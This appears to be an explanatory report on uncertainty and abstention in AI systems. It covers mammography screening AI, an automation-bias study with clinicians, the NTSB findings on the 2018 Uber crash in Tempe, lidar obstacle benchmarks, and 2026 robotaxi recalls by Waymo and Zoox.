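The AI's AUROC for cancer was 96% on the examinations it was certain about and 87% on the rest, so its certainty was a useful guide to its performance. It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, who would be more likely to have radiologists read their mammograms. About 19% of recalled women would have been recalled by the AI alone. The AI would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, because it was certain the mammogram was normal.

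Extra readings can be quick. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested an AI that flagged mammograms for another look, which differs from abstaining but creates the same kind of work. The AI flagged 1,345 examinations (12.4%), which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or about 122 extra readings per cancer. Roughly 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one. Readers dismissed more than half of the flagged cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

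The Dutch study reused radiologists' readings from 2003 to 2018, so it assumes that a radiologist who receives a referral reads the mammogram as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them.

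Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the AI deferred to the clinician whenever its prediction was wrong, and the prediction was withheld. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction, and the matching decisions made without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
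| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not one. The diseases the AI did predict may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness might also explain part of the difference. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and a real system would choose less accurately.

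The penalty for a referral in Chow's rule should therefore include the reviewer's mistakes. If the penalty for time is 0.1 and the reviewer is wrong on 8% of such cases, the full penalty is 0.18, and the classifier should answer whenever it is more than 82% likely to be right. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also warns that experts disagree and that hurried corrections can be wrong. It proposes a third option, asking the clinician for a small piece of help when that is likely to settle the case.

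The clinicians in the experiment got 45% of the withheld decisions wrong, which would lower the threshold to 45%. Referral was still the better choice, since only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Experience with such tools might reduce reviewers' mistakes. Among clinicians who had used them before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points among the others. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues could not separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

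## The Tempe crash and later robotaxi recalls: unfamiliar objects on the road

A clinic can wait for a dermatologist to review a photograph, but a car at 44 mph travels about 65 feet every second, even if its software hasn't identified what is ahead. On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash.

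The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., with the street lights on, the car was travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

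### Labels that carried a direction of travel

The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the label determined the object's "goal", an assumption about where such an object would go.

| Label | Assumed motion |
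| --- | --- |
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Along the lane |
| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Along the lane |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal, but a path based on observed speed if the label stayed the same |
| Other | None, so the system treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path |

The system predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had already detected the object. But whenever the label changed, the system stopped using that history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

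A woman walking a bicycle across traffic did not fit any of these patterns well. The system could have predicted that she was crossing only if it had consistently labeled her a "pedestrian", and it never gave her that label.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table combines the labels and paths that the NTSB extracted from the car's data. Radar produced the first label and lidar the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
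| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
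| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds before the emergency, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

Changing labels were only part of the problem, because the system also mispredicted the pedestrian's path when a label had lasted long enough for it to use some tracking history. At 3.9 seconds before impact, and again at 2.5, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle there. At 1.2 seconds, it correctly predicted a collision because she had reached the car's own lane and it predicted that a bicycle would follow that lane. It still did not predict that she would cross the road.

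Her earlier positions were better evidence than any of the labels. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds, which the lane widths place about 20 feet from the kerb. A straight line through these two points gives a walking speed of 5.9 feet per second and puts her 43 feet from the kerb at impact, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 33 to 47 feet. Two positions, without any label, were therefore enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead. The car was still 243 feet away then and needed roughly 140 feet to stop, even with the limits Uber had set on braking. Live sensor readings are noisier than positions worked out afterwards, so a real system might have needed a few more readings.

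The NTSB does not establish why the labels kept changing or how many people with bicycles appeared in the system's training data. It attributes both the missing "pedestrian" label and the wrong predicted path to the lack of a crosswalk. But it also says the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing, so the lack of a crosswalk explains the wrong path better than the missing label.

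Uber knew that pedestrians crossed between junctions. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the operators' training covered them. The assumption that an object in a lane follows the lane was designed into the system rather than learned from data. It had a similar effect to a learned prior, because the system gave more weight to the usual behaviour than to the evidence of the woman's movement.

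### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber said it did this because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

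The car travelled about 61 feet during that second. The system relied on the operator but did not alert her when the second began.

Once that second had passed, the system would brake if it could still prevent a collision within its permitted braking limit. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. By then it was too late to avoid hitting Herzberg. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

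Braking earlier could have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact, even without preventing the crash. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum braking force, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the car's manufacturer,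 but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a track, where the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The Board's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

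It also named three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The Board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras that faced the operators. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Board named two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

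The Board's statement of probable cause does not mention the wrong labels. The Board expects a system under development to make such mistakes, and criticises Uber for not managing the risk with other safeguards. Better labels might have prevented the crash, as might an attentive operator or the Volvo's own automatic braking.

Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, and braked without the one-second wait, even if braking could only make an impact less severe. Uber ran this software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph,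 so this does not show how often the new version would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### Why a moving car cannot simply abstain

The system labeled an object "other" when it could not identify it, which was a form of abstention. But the car still had to predict where the object would be, and it predicted that objects labeled "other" would stay still. Even when a classifier declines to label an object, the car's planning software has to choose an action, and continuing at the same speed is one of the options.

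Sudden stops create risks, even though stopping is an obvious default. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking. Arizona's rules require driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if their driving system fails, but a car stopped on a freeway or in front of a fire engine can be a hazard.

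Designers can instead keep several explanations of an object open. Suppose that a system gives an object in the next lane a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that it expects 1% of such vehicles, 10% of such bicycles and 60% of such pedestrians to cross into the car's lane. The overall chance of crossing is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 15.5%.

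A system that keeps only the most likely label, "vehicle", would put the chance at 1%. Combining the chances across all labels also makes a change of label matter less, because a small shift in the evidence changes the total only slightly.

The car can then match its response to the risk. Chow's rule, which weighs a wrong label against a referral, gives a single threshold. But a car has several options with different drawbacks, so a small chance of a collision can justify easing off and a larger one can justify hard braking. Slowing early has little downside and greatly shortens the stopping distance. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 95 feet to stop from 45 mph but only 29 feet from 25 mph. Slowing early also gives the sensors more time to collect evidence before the car reaches the object.

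Some fleets let a remote worker help a car that cannot resolve a situation. This takes time, so it works better for a car that has already stopped or slowed down than for one with 1.2 seconds left before a crash. A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly, as Uber did by excluding heavy rain and snow. Declining a whole trip, rather than a single object, is the closest thing to abstention in driving.

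### Finding obstacles without naming them

A car doesn't need to identify an object as a mattress or a ladder to avoid it. Some researchers therefore train and test systems to find anything unexpected on the road. RoadObstacle21, a set of camera images from Germany and Switzerland, includes 31 types of obstacle, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) explains that they all have the same label, "obstacle".

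Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, introduced a similar test for lidar, which records a scene as points in three dimensions. The test has 72 driving sequences containing unexpected objects. Some were already on the road, and the researchers added others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. A detector has to find the points that belong to these objects. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists results on the validation set for two standard methods, a deep ensemble and MC dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

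| Measure | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for points | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| FPR@95 for points | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| Average precision for points | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Unknown objects found | 17.7% | 3.5% |

Road benchmarks usually count unknown objects as the positive class, so FPR@95 here is the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged. Average precision is the share of flagged points that belong to unknown objects, averaged over different thresholds.

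The ensemble's AUROC of 90.9% is less impressive than it looks because unknown points are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 points belong to a surfboard. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown points, the ensemble would flag 95 of them, along with about 37,000 points on the road, walls and other cars. A car couldn't drive if it braked for every flagged point. When the researchers count whole objects instead of points, the ensemble finds fewer than one in five.

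These two methods are baselines, not the best current detectors, so the figures reflect the difficulty of the task more than the field's progress. Newer tests also cover harder conditions. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) collected 52 real driving scenes, including some at night and in rain and snow, and kept unknown objects out of the training scenes.

In Tempe, Uber's lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact and labelled her an unknown object, which a test of this kind would count as a success. The system then treated her as stationary. A benchmark that scores only detection would miss this error, so developers also have to test what the car does after it detects an object.

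### The 2026 recalls

Three recalls from 2026 concern robotaxis with no driver to take over. Companies describe the defect themselves in reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

| Hazard | Company | Vehicles | Failure to recognise it? | Failure to respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooded road | Waymo | 3,791 | No, the car detected possible flooding | Yes, it slowed but continued |
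| Freeway work zone | Waymo | 3,871 | Yes in Phoenix, possibly in the San Francisco Bay Area | Possibly in the Bay Area |
| Heavy smoke | Zoox | 105 | Possibly | Possibly |

The flood recall is the clearest case of a hazard that a car detected but did not respond to properly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that on April 20 came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away without injuring anyone. Slowing down only delayed the car's entry into the water, though it is usually a sensible response to uncertainty. Waymo does not explain why the car continued or what probability its software assigned to the water being impassable.

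The work-zone recall covers two groups of events. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says these cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. A car could have recognised the cones and still driven between them to avoid another hazard, so the Bay Area events may not all have been failures of recognition.

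Zoox's wording also leaves the question open. The company says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software "may not detect and respond to" heavy smoke. On June 20, one of its empty cars drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, where nobody had yet put out cones. It then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The car evidently reacted to something, but Zoox does not say whether it was the smoke, a fire engine or another obstacle. The company found no other similar event. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that in the week before Zoox announced the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

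In all three reports, the field for the cause of the defect is blank. None describes how often floods, work zones or smoke appeared in the training data, so blaming poor training coverage would be a guess. The reports also omit the number of miles driven and the number of hazards handled correctly, so they cannot show how often these failures happen.

The remedies use several of the fallbacks available to a moving car. After the flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix. For work zones, it restricted freeway driving until a software update was ready. The updated cars slow down when they detect a possible work zone, instead of waiting for a definite detection, and Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one. Zoox updated its software to improve how cars detect and respond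 to smoke, and strengthened its measures for keeping them away from active fires.

Zoox's car also had remote help on June 20. After it drove into the fire scene and stopped, a remote worker guided it as it reversed.
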